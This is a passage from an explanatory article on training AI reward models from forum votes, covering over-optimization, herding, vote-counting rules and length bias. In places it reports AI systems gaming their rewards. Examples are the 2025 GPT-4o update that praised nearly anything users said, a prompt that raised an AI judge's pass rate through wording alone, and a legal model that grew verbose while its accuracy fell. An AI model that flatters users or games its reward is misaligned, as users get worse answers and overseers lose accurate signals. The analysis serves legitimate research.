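M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL distance, σ the spread of true reward, and p the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Developers should let K grow roughly with log(pM), since letting it grow faster risks over-optimization. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable reward grew roughly in line with the formula. If p is 1 and K is not the tighter limit, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 15 million raises the ceiling on reward by only about 19%.

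Both experiments define true quality as whatever the labeling model prefers, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its labels. They don't measure the critics' main concern, the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a second source of over-optimization. More votes can bring a reward model closer to its labels but can't close that gap.

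True quality under best-of-n does not always rise and then fall as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under common conditions it has at most one turning point, so it can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an inaccurate reward does no harm if it overrates every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks them perfectly. In another case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in finding defects neither improved nor worsened.

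The outcome also depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a measure's errors are normally distributed, its correlation with the goal fades only slowly as selection gets stricter. When huge errors are more common, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative. Vote counts are very uneven, but training on pairs of posts uses only which one got more votes, so a viral joke's win counts the same as any other. The greater danger is that the reward model will wildly overrate text unlike anything on the forum.

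Critics have to show that the errors in votes favor particular kinds of answers, and that assistants can easily produce those answers. Pointing out that votes are imperfect isn't enough.

### How developers limit the pressure

Defenders reasonably reply that developers don't have to optimize a vote-trained reward to the point of damage. Developers can penalize drift from the original policy, combine several rewards, and use automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and code. In curated fine-tuning, votes are also only one of several signals.

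A modest amount of reliable checking can overcome a strong pull from appeal. Suppose developers in the worked example add an accurate check of quality, so that quality counts five times as much in the score. With the narrow spread of 0.3 and appeal independent of quality, the gain in quality rises from 0.15 to 0.44, out of a possible 0.53. With a correlation of −0.5 between appeal and quality, a loss of 0.12 becomes a gain of 0.40.

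The drift penalty is weaker protection. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't steer it in a better direction. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls it the main control in practice, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original policy, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

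A policy can also pick up a harmful style without moving far from its starting point by the usual measure, KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and more legalese. This model was specialized and was not trained on forum votes. But in *KARMA*, all six models trained on ordinary chat prompts with a Reddit-based reward also did worse on a test of common misconceptions, despite a drift penalty.

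Combining rewards can also fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Offline tests had looked good, and users in the trial had preferred the new version. According to Lambert's account of the company's postmortem, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the primary rewards. Lambert's own intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. The ratings came from the people asking the questions, not from onlookers, so the incident is evidence about mixed rewards rather than about community votes.

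### Advice and opinion

Automatic checks are the strongest part of the defenders' reply, but they don't cover questions such as whether to leave a job, how to deal with a feuding sibling or whether a tax is fair. As the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* puts it, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." On such questions, a competent assistant's answers may all be adequate, and good advice may be unwelcome. The worked example suggests that selecting on votes is most likely to do harm in these cases.

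Warmth and readability help make advice useful, so quality and appeal are harder to separate here. Defenders can fairly object that some of what looks like appeal should count as quality. That objection doesn't cover advice that wins votes by confirming what the forum already believes.

Curated comparisons help with these questions only to the extent that raters and voters have different tastes. The annotators in Movva and colleagues' study dislike jokes, so their judgments should offset Reddit voters' fondness for jokes. But if raters and voters both favor long, confident answers, adding the raters' judgments will reinforce that preference.

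## The case that the choice of forum and counting rule decides

An intermediate view holds that a vote's value depends on who votes, what they are voting on, and how developers turn the result into a label, whereas advocates and critics of forum training both tend to treat votes as one kind of data. Even a single site contains very different groups of voters. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMPO* that Reddit's AskHistorians and History forums take similar questions, but only AskHistorians has a rule calling for detailed academic answers with cited sources, so an unsourced anecdote could do well in History and fail in AskHistorians.

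If this position is right, developers who pick forums carefully and repair the labels can avoid much of the harm that critics fear. The evidence that the forum matters is fairly good, but the repairs have had mixed results.

### Three forums compared

Before choosing Stack Exchange for their large runs, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 preference pairs from each of three sites and trained the same 7B language model on each set. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models. Guessing would score about 50%.

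| Test | Stack Exchange | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench (includes answers with planted errors) | 72.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| RMB (labels mostly from GPT-4) | 76.7 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| Questions with checkable answers | 62.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 62.8 | 55.1 | 60.2 |

Stack Exchange led on every test. Reddit scored 8 points higher than Quora on RewardBench but 5 points lower at predicting what Chatbot Arena users would choose. How good a source a forum is can therefore depend on the purpose.

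Wang and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that moderation explains the lead. They noticed that Stack Exchange has few extremely short replies, and they suggest that its moderators remove replies without substance. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the lead, although programming and mathematics dominate Stack Exchange and also feature heavily in the tests. When the team trained only on the site's 170 or so smaller boards, leaving out both subjects, the reward model still scored 85.7 on RewardBench and 62.7 on the Chatbot Arena choices. This suggests that the lead comes from something the boards share, such as their rules or the kind of people who join.

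However, the boards have more in common than moderation. The comparison also gives a single figure for all of Reddit, so it can't show whether a strictly moderated forum such as AskHistorians would have matched Stack Exchange.

### Filtering votes with another reward model

Developers can try to remove a forum's unreliable votes. Wang and colleagues used an existing 72B reward model to score both answers in each pair, then deleted the pair if the losing answer scored higher.

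| Test | Quora, before and after | Stack Exchange, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.0 → 85.4 | 84.4 → 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 → 74.4 | 72.5 → 73.5 |
| Questions with checkable answers | 57.7 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 64.1 |
| Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 60.2 → 62.2 | 62.8 → 63.5 |

Filtering the data improved the Quora reward model a great deal and the Stack Exchange model very little. The researchers take this as a sign that Stack Exchange's votes were cleaner to begin with, which fits the view that the forum matters. But after filtering, the Quora model slightly outscored the Stack Exchange model on the first two tests, possibly because both were then largely learning the preferences of the model that did the filtering.

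Wang and colleagues similarly argue that filtering leads a new reward model to adopt the old one's way of judging. Filtering also brought little benefit at a larger scale. When they filtered 2 million Stack Exchange pairs with two different models, separately and together, RewardBench accuracy went from 85.9 without filtering to between 85.7 and 86.9. The filtering models themselves scored 88.3 and 91.9, so a developer who has a good enough filter already has a better reward model than the one that filtering produces, although the new one may be smaller and cheaper to run.

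Bias in the filter is the more serious problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined the opinions that reward models favor on controversial topics. It found that the models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Along with mistaken votes, a filter with such a bias would delete the votes that contradict the bias and could have been used to correct it. The remaining data would then appear to support the bias unanimously.

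### Counting the size of a win

Ordinary reward-model training ignores the vote margin. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace the all-or-nothing label with an estimate of how strongly people prefer the winner:

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts, and c is the number of imaginary votes added to each side so that a few real votes can't produce an extreme estimate. With c = 1, a vote of 101 to 9 gives a target of 0.91, and 15 to 14 gives 0.52.

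Training then pushes the model's predicted probability toward the target instead of toward 1. The loss on a pair is lowest when the gap between the two rewards equals ln((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)), which is 2.3 for the landslide and 0.06 for the near tie. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can keep widening it.

Cho and colleagues built vote counts into DPO, the method that trains an assistant directly on pairs of answers, and trained on the Stanford Reddit data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each assistant's answers to 805 prompts with those the same model gave before preference training. For a 7B LLaMA model, the win rate was 55.4% with vote counts and 32.7% with ordinary DPO, so ordinary DPO had made the assistant worse.

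Most of that improvement didn't depend on the votes. A cruder fix, which ignores vote counts and assumes every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, reached 52.1%. After a correction for answer length, the vote-based version's win rate was 49.6%, no better than before preference training. With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the cruder fix didn't help, and the vote-based version beat ordinary DPO by about one point, within the margin of error. The choice of c made a larger difference. Pythia's win rate was 49.1% at c = 0.3, 57.1% at c = 1 and 48.3% at c = 30.

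The formula also assumes that each voter chose between the two comments. Reddit readers vote on comments one at a time, and many never scroll down to the second, so a score of 101 to 9 may partly reflect how many people saw each comment. If the audience's taste is the problem, counting the margin can make that problem worse. In the Stanford data, comments that won by a large margin were about 15% longer than those that won narrowly, so the vote-based methods produced longer answers.

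In one thread from the data, someone asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. A one-line reply saying that nerves are unevenly distributed, and telling readers to look up the rest, got 21 votes. A reply explaining how wet hair shields the scalp got 9. Ordinary training sets a 100% target for preferring the one-line reply. The formula lowers that target to 69%, but the assistant still learns to prefer it.

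Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote gap hardly matters. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in net votes and trained a separate reward model on each group.

| Difference in net votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Choices of Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 63.1 |
| 3–5 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 62.6 |
| 6–10 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| 11 or more | 85.2 | 71.1 | 62.5 |

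Training on narrow wins produced a model that did worse on RewardBench and better on RM-Bench, so neither kind of pair is clearly better. This result is compatible with Cho and colleagues' results. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. A still wins 68% of the labels. Given enough data, random errors shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is higher, and these benchmarks measure only which is higher. The size of the gap matters later, when developers train a policy, because it determines how strongly training favors one answer over another. Vote counts, if they help, should therefore help at that stage.

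### Telling the model which community is voting

Kumar and colleagues put the name of the subreddit in front of each question, so that a model can learn that two communities would upvote different answers. Their dataset has 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. In each pair, the winning comment must have been posted later than the losing one, as in the Stanford data, and must also have at least twice as many votes.

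Reward models gained little from information about the subreddit. Their accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on science (from 66.1% to 66.2%), 0.8 on politics and 1.2 on gender and sexuality.

The effect was larger for assistants trained with DPO. Human judges preferred the community-aware assistant's answers 46.5% of the time and the ordinary assistant's 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. On r/Conservative the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%. The label also had to name the correct subreddit. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written for a randomly chosen subreddit won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written for the correct one.

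The judges in these tests were asked which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit, so a win shows a better fit with the audience, not necessarily a better answer. Only 58% of the human judges used the subreddit even occasionally, and the rest browsed it for a few minutes before judging.

Naming the community helped most when it was hard to guess from the question. This suggests that a model trained without labels may already be adjusting its answers to the audience implied by a question's wording. Explicit labels at least let developers control this adjustment. Developers could train a model on many communities and then always ask it for answers in the style of a strict one, such as AskHistorians. However, results on the history forums were mixed in the human tests, and an assistant could learn to write answers that look sourced without checking any sources.

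The same control can also teach conformity, since an assistant given the name of a political forum will tend to give answers that the forum's majority already likes. Members who disagree don't show up in the training data, because Reddit publishes only vote totals. Kumar and colleagues warn that such models could pick up a community's stereotypes and reinforce echo chambers, and they recommend combining the method with others that present several viewpoints. Labels may also represent a group badly. Elle tried prompting reward models to favor a target group's preferences, but this was not enough to overcome the models' biases.

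### Adding pairs built from principles

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) kept the votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange threads and added pairs of answers for which they had decided in advance why one should be preferred.

| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
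| Grounding | A language model's answer using relevant search results | Its answer without them |
| Truthfulness | A language model's answer | A version with its factual claims corrupted |
| Good evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant ones |
| Thoroughness | A combination of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

For the wrong answers in the relevance pairs, the researchers picked popular answers to the related questions more often than unpopular ones. A reward model therefore couldn't identify the wrong answer by its length, style or links, and had to compare it with the question. They also had people check the pairs, and dropped any pair in which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

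The next test used machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. A small reward model with 220 million parameters, trained on votes alone, agreed with the human majority on only 38.3% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Adding the relevance pairs lowered agreement to 34.2%, and adding the grounding pairs as well raised it to 56.5%. With all five principles, agreement reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

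Rosset and colleagues attribute the poor start to noisy votes, a lack of off-topic answers on Stack Exchange, and the difference in style between people's answers and a language model's. This style difference affects every reward model trained on votes, because the model learns mostly from human answers but scores machine-written ones. Size seems to help, though, since Wang and colleagues' 7B model predicted people's choices between chatbot replies better than chance after training only on Stack Exchange votes. The two studies used different tests, but a large reward model would probably gain less from these extra pairs than the small one did.

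Training on one principle can also lower accuracy on another. When the researchers added the truthfulness pairs, the small model's accuracy on held-out grounding pairs, with the search results supplied, fell from 69.5% to 22.8%. It rose to 79.0% with the full set. Even a 7B version could overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers. The researchers did not train an assistant with any of these models.

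The method works best when developers can say what makes an answer better and can deliberately write a worse one. They can add factual errors to an explanation of photosynthesis, but it is much harder to write a provably worse answer for someone asking whether to move back in with their parents. For questions like that, votes would still provide most of the training signal.

### Crediting agreement between opposed groups

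Developers could also change the rule for choosing the winning answer. Suppose a forum has 100 voters, 80 in one camp and 20 in another. Answer P pleases 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, while answer Q pleases 70% of each. P has 74% approval overall and Q has 70%, so a plain count picks P without showing how few people in the smaller camp liked it.

The simplest alternative is max-min agreement, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes as ranking each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. P then scores 10% and Q scores 70%. The method requires knowing who belongs to which group.

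Community Notes, the feature that lets users of the social network X attach context to misleading posts, infers the camps from how people have rated notes in the past. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score. If the two camps in the example have viewpoints of +1 and −1 and are equally lenient, P gets a base of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, while Q gets a base of 0.7 and no slant, so Q has the higher score.

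An earlier version of the feature required 84% of ratings to be "helpful," which coordinated groups could exploit. Wojcik and colleagues found that the new formula was better at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations considered helpful. People who saw the selected notes on posts were also less likely to reshare those posts.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using this score to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a note, then calculate i_n from those predictions as the reward. They warn that this method could produce notes that are persuasive but wrong, or bland notes in an "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new.

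A method can have this name without using a cross-group rule. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name for a method that takes its preference pairs from citations, a measure of popularity much closer to an ordinary vote count.

SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops the Grok models, has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's note-writing system, which uses this model alongside the standard Grok 4.20. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

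Those figures don't isolate the effect of the training, because the whole system also selects promising posts, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. They also measure raters' approval, which is what the training aims for, so they can't rule out that some approved notes are persuasive but wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI systems could submit notes.

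On Community Notes, human raters judge every note before the public sees it. An ordinary assistant lacks this safeguard because nobody rates its answer to a private question before the user reads it. The reward model's prediction of what people would accept replaces their judgment.

Applying the rule to forum data is also difficult because it requires each person's votes, and Reddit publishes only totals. Developers could instead adapt Kumar and colleagues' method by having a reward model predict how several communities would score an answer, then using the lowest score. However, telling their model which community was judging changed its average accuracy by little more than a percentage point, so its predictions for different communities may be too similar for the lowest score to mean much.

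Even with perfect data, scoring answers by agreement between camps would not remove tastes that both camps share, such as a liking for long or confident answers. It can also penalize a correct answer when one camp is wrong about the question, because max-min agreement lets that camp veto the answer and the Community Notes formula treats it as slanted.

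## Do votes track correctness?

Training on votes can make a reward model favor correct answers only if voters tend to favor them, however developers count the votes. Researchers who study votes are cautious about assuming that voters do. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, treat a high Reddit score as a sign of the community's approval, not as a guarantee of accuracy.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if people vote independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to choose correctly, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If 101 such voters each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the majority is correct about 98% of the time.

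The conditions behind this result can fail on forums. Readers may vote on the top answer without ever reaching the others, so different groups of readers judge different answers. Voters may also follow the running tally, which is called herding. If only three of the 101 voters judge for themselves and everyone else follows their majority, the overall majority is right 65% of the time. Voters may also be unable to check the answer. If a plausible mistake leaves each voter with a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that chance further.

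### Order and visibility

On Hacker News, where people vote on links about technology, chance differences in timing can greatly affect how many votes a link gets. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) selected links that had entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended on the scores and ages of the other links at that moment. Links that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page.

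Stoddard then estimated how many votes each link would have received if the same number of people had seen each link with its score hidden. The data were snapshots of Hacker News and five subreddits, taken every ten minutes over two weeks in 2014. The model treats the rate of voting as a product of the link's position, age, current score and appeal, so it can estimate appeal separately from the other three. The correlation between estimated appeal and actual score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Stoddard concluded that popularity reflected quality better than expected.

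But "quality" here means the votes a link would get under equal exposure, so a false story that most readers like would count as high quality. The study suggests that visibility distorts the audience's preferences less than one might fear, but it doesn't show that those preferences are accurate.

It also leaves out links that almost nobody saw. Of about 5,000 links submitted to Hacker News in those two weeks, only 1,500 reached the main ranking. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. If voters overlook a correct answer in the same way, it will either be the lower-voted answer in its training pairs or not appear in any.

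*The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) used a dozen features to predict which answer a voter would choose, based on five years of votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. An answer's place on the page and its share of all the words in the thread were among the strongest predictors. The writer's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered little. On technical boards, when a page had many answers, a model that used only their order predicted votes about as well as the full model.

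The researchers infer that when a question has many answers, voters rely on shortcuts instead of evaluating every one. That is plausible, but Stack Exchange lists the highest-scoring answers first, so an answer near the top may attract votes because it is better. Questions with many answers also get more views, and the extra votes from those views could make the existing order a better guide to quality.

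### Herding

A high score can attract votes even if it doesn't move an answer up the page. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a randomized test of this on a news site similar to Reddit. The site ranked comments by recency, not by score. Over five months, the researchers gave some new comments an arbitrary first vote and left others alone. Of 101,281 comments, 4,049 got an upvote and 1,942 got a downvote, according to a newspaper report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa.

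*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor 2013, *Science*) describes an experiment that gave comments artificial votes at random. The assignment had to be random because a comment with a high score might simply be good. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to correct them with upvotes, and the effects canceled out. By following the same users over time, the researchers also found that the votes changed people's opinions, not just how many people voted.

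According to MIT News, herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, information technology or general news. The information technology result suggests that herding may also be less of a problem on technical forums, although comments on technology news differ from answers to programming questions.

A later experiment on Reddit produced a different pattern. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments, and checked their scores after four days.

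| Artificial vote | Effect on posts' average score | Effect on comments' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11% | no significant increase |
| Downvote | −5% | −37% |

The researchers attribute most of the gain from upvotes to greater visibility, since Reddit ranks posts partly by score. They suspect a downvote hurts comments so much because Reddit shows only 200 by default, so in a long thread one downvote can push a comment out of view. Reward models train on comments and answers, so on Reddit an unlucky early downvote may be a bigger problem than a lucky upvote.

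Voters on Stack Exchange can also follow the asker's acceptance mark. Burghardt and colleagues found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the mark was the only obvious change. Developers who add points for acceptance therefore count the asker's opinion twice. The researchers also found that askers relied on shortcuts more than voters did, which is a reason to give acceptance less weight than Anthropic's 2021 formula did.

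### Correcting for position and herding together

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to remove both effects from Stack Exchange votes. They modeled the chance that a vote on an answer is positive:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length and D is its position, with 1 at the top. The sigmoid is the function the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn score gaps into probabilities. The fitted values of λ and β measure how much voters respond to earlier votes and to position. If β is 2 and the other terms are zero, a vote on an answer is positive 73% of the time when the answer is at the top and 60% of the time when it is in fourth place.

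Fitting the model to the whole sequence of votes gives an estimate of q. An upvote counts for more if the answer was low on the page at the time, and a vote against the majority counts for more than a vote with it. The model does not account for people who read an answer without voting.

To test the correction, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how helpful each answer was. In eight representative communities, the rank correlation between net votes and these ratings was only 0.06 to 0.18. If ties are ignored, votes and ratings put about 53% to 59% of answer pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. After the correction, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.26, or roughly 57% to 63% of pairs, and it improved in seven of the eight communities.

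Position and herding therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remains. It's hard to say how much of the rest is the voters' fault. GPT-4o rated helpfulness without checking answers against a key, so it could be wrong too. It also saw other users' comments on each answer, so its ratings were not fully independent of the community's opinion.

The fitted model also shows differences between communities. Voters on mathematical boards tended to agree with the majority, which Liu and colleagues connect to mathematics being exact and provable. People who check the same proof separately should reach the same verdict, so agreement on these boards may reflect accuracy as much as copying.

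### Voters who cannot check the answer

Programmers can easily see whether code runs, but seeing whether it is secure is much harder. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) used criteria from earlier research to label 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code. They labeled 785 secure and 644 insecure.

Neither votes nor acceptance marks distinguished secure answers from insecure ones. The insecure answers had a higher average score (14, compared with 5), probably because a few very popular answers raised it, but a rank-based test found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Even among answers from users with very high reputations, 34% were insecure.

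One group of 32 nearly identical answers shows how this happens. The askers were trying to set up encrypted connections and were often getting errors. The suggested code stopped the errors by making the program trust any security certificate, so it no longer checked whether it was connected to the right server. Askers accepted 13 of these answers. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a real product, and six others had comments pointing out the problem. The other 25 had no warning. Voters who tried the code could see that the errors had stopped, but running it didn't show them that the connection was no longer secure.

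Fischer and colleagues looked only at code that appeared more than once on the site, and they compared answers across different questions. Reward models train on answers to the same question, where a secure answer might still get more votes than an insecure one.

Some of the insecure answers were also older, and researchers exposed weaknesses in the recommended methods only after the answers were posted. In one thread, the asker accepted a 2011 answer that recommended DES, an outdated encryption method, and a secure answer appeared in 2013. If the older answer stayed ahead in votes, training on plain vote counts would teach a reward model to prefer DES. The Stanford timing rule would exclude this pair.

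The evidence on medical and legal answers is less direct. The Stanford dataset contains 23,287 pairs from Reddit's legaladvice forum and 7,219 from AskDocs, but only 3,541 from AskHistorians. Its creators warn that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments don't cite sources, though they name AskHistorians, which has a rule on sources, as an exception. A person who follows legal advice may not learn for months whether it was right, and most of the people who voted on it will never find out.

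Checking an answer carefully also takes much longer than most voters are likely to spend. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), hired experts in seven fields compared pairs of long answers and explained their choices. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

Upvoted mistakes can now reach people through AI search, without any reward model. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, the site's AI search feature, using 10,000 questions from 20 communities, including AskDocs and legaladvice. The feature strongly favored comments that were already prominent, and it was more likely to use formal, directive comments than personal accounts. The audit did not measure accuracy, but a popular mistake written as firm advice would have a good chance of being selected.

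### What the pair-making rules can remove

The Stanford timing rule removes the advantage of being posted early, but it cannot identify a good late answer that nobody saw. A later comment may also have gained votes because of where it appeared on the page.

Developers can limit the effect of herding by using only pairs of answers where one has a clear lead in votes. A boost of 25%, the average in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, would raise a score of 12 to 15, which is enough to beat an answer with 14 but not one with 24. Kumar and colleagues require the winner to have at least twice as many votes as the loser, which should exclude most pairs that an average amount of herding could have decided. This rule would not exclude the rarer cases where early votes grow into a huge lead. Liu and colleagues' correction is more thorough, but it needs a history of votes, which Stack Exchange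 releases and Reddit does not.

No rule based only on votes and posting times can correct the errors of voters who couldn't check the answer. Correcting them requires other information, such as an expert's judgment, a test of the code, or the deliberately falsified answers that Rosset and colleagues added to their training data.

### When the top-voted answer is not very good

Votes can only rank the answers that people wrote. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave an early indication of how much this matters. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Their best system generated 64 answers to each question and picked the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human comparisons. Contractors preferred that answer to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time, with ties counted as half.

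The researchers tried to make the comparison with Reddit answers fair by removing citations from the system's answers, hiring contractors who had not seen their detailed criteria, and giving them only brief instructions. The researchers still placed more trust in a separate comparison with answers that people had written using the same browser, which the system won 56% of the time. In the Reddit comparison, the contractors had difficulty checking facts without citations, and differences in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit. They were also told not to follow links in Reddit answers, and they were not asked to judge whether answers were original and simple, as forum users want.

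The contractors never compared two Reddit answers, so the 69% figure doesn't show that voters picked the wrong one. Nakano and colleagues note that many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers, and the best of those may still be poor. Rosset and colleagues found a smaller gap on Stack Exchange, where annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to the top-voted human answers by 57% to 43%. A reward model trained on threads with only weak answers can learn which of them are better, but it gets no examples of good ones.

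### Where votes are a fair guide

Votes are most likely to track correctness when a wrong answer fails quickly and visibly, and when the voters know the subject. The Qwen team's largest reward model improved on every test with checkable answers after training on Stack Exchange votes, which suggests that those votes contain information about correctness. The table's ratings for some typical questions are judgments based on the evidence, not measurements.

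| Question | Can voters check the answer? | Are votes a fair guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this program crash? | Yes, by running the fix | Usually |
| Is this proof valid? | Yes, if they know the mathematics | Usually, on expert boards |
| Is this login code secure? | Only if they are specialists | No |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | Rarely, and the outcome comes late | Weak |
| Why did this empire collapse? | Only by reading the sources | Better where moderators require sources |

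Choosing a good forum is therefore not enough, because the question about the crash and the question about the login code could both appear on Stack Overflow, with the same voters and rules. Developers would have to rely on votes only for questions where an ordinary voter could have noticed a mistake, and use expert judgments or automatic tests for the rest.

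## Length, confidence and humor

A correct answer can be long or short, blunt or hedged, solemn or funny. If voters favor some of these surface features, a reward model trained on their votes will probably learn to score answers with those features higher. Researchers have studied length closely in vote-trained reward models. Most of the evidence on confidence and tone comes from models trained on other kinds of comparisons, and the evidence on humor comes mainly from Reddit votes.

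### How much a vote-trained model relies on length

Wang and colleagues asked whether their reward model favored longer answers more than the voters did. They used the phi coefficient, which measures how closely two either-or facts go together. To calculate it, number the two answers in each pair 1 and 2 at random, then record which one is longer and which one the voters preferred:

phi = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

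Here a is the number of pairs in which answer 1 is both longer and preferred, and d is the number in which answer 2 is both. b is the number in which answer 1 is longer but voters preferred answer 2, and c is the number in which answer 2 is longer but voters preferred answer 1. Because the numbering is random, phi is about 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. A phi of 0 means length and votes are unrelated, and a phi of 1 means the longer answer always won.

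Phi can be calculated for the model in the same way, using its choices instead of the votes. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time, so the voters' phi is 0.20. The model's early accuracy was 82% on pairs that the longer answer had won and 57% on the others, so it would choose the longer answer in about 66% of all pairs, for a phi of 0.33. If its accuracy on the second group later rose to 70%, its phi would fall to 0.22. A model that predicted every vote correctly would have the same phi as the voters, 0.20.

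The real results followed this pattern, and the gap between the model and the voters tended to shrink with more data and larger models. The researchers also counted Markdown formatting marks, which affected both the voters and the model less than length did. They suggest that the model first learns whatever explains most of the pairs. The remaining pairs contradict what it has learned, so it can improve further only by finding features that explain both groups.

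The voters' own preference for longer replies may be partly justified. Wang and colleagues point out that a longer reply usually took more effort to write and may be better as a result. Across all the Stack Exchange replies they collected, length and votes were only weakly related.

### What happens when an assistant trains on the reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length from the preference data to the finished assistant. They trained 7B reward models on three datasets, then used each model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. One dataset had 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs labeled by votes, and another had human comparisons from the WebGPT project. In the third, a synthetic dataset called RLCD, a language model wrote the worse answers after being told to be unhelpful.

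| | WebGPT (human raters) | Stack Exchange (votes) | RLCD (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
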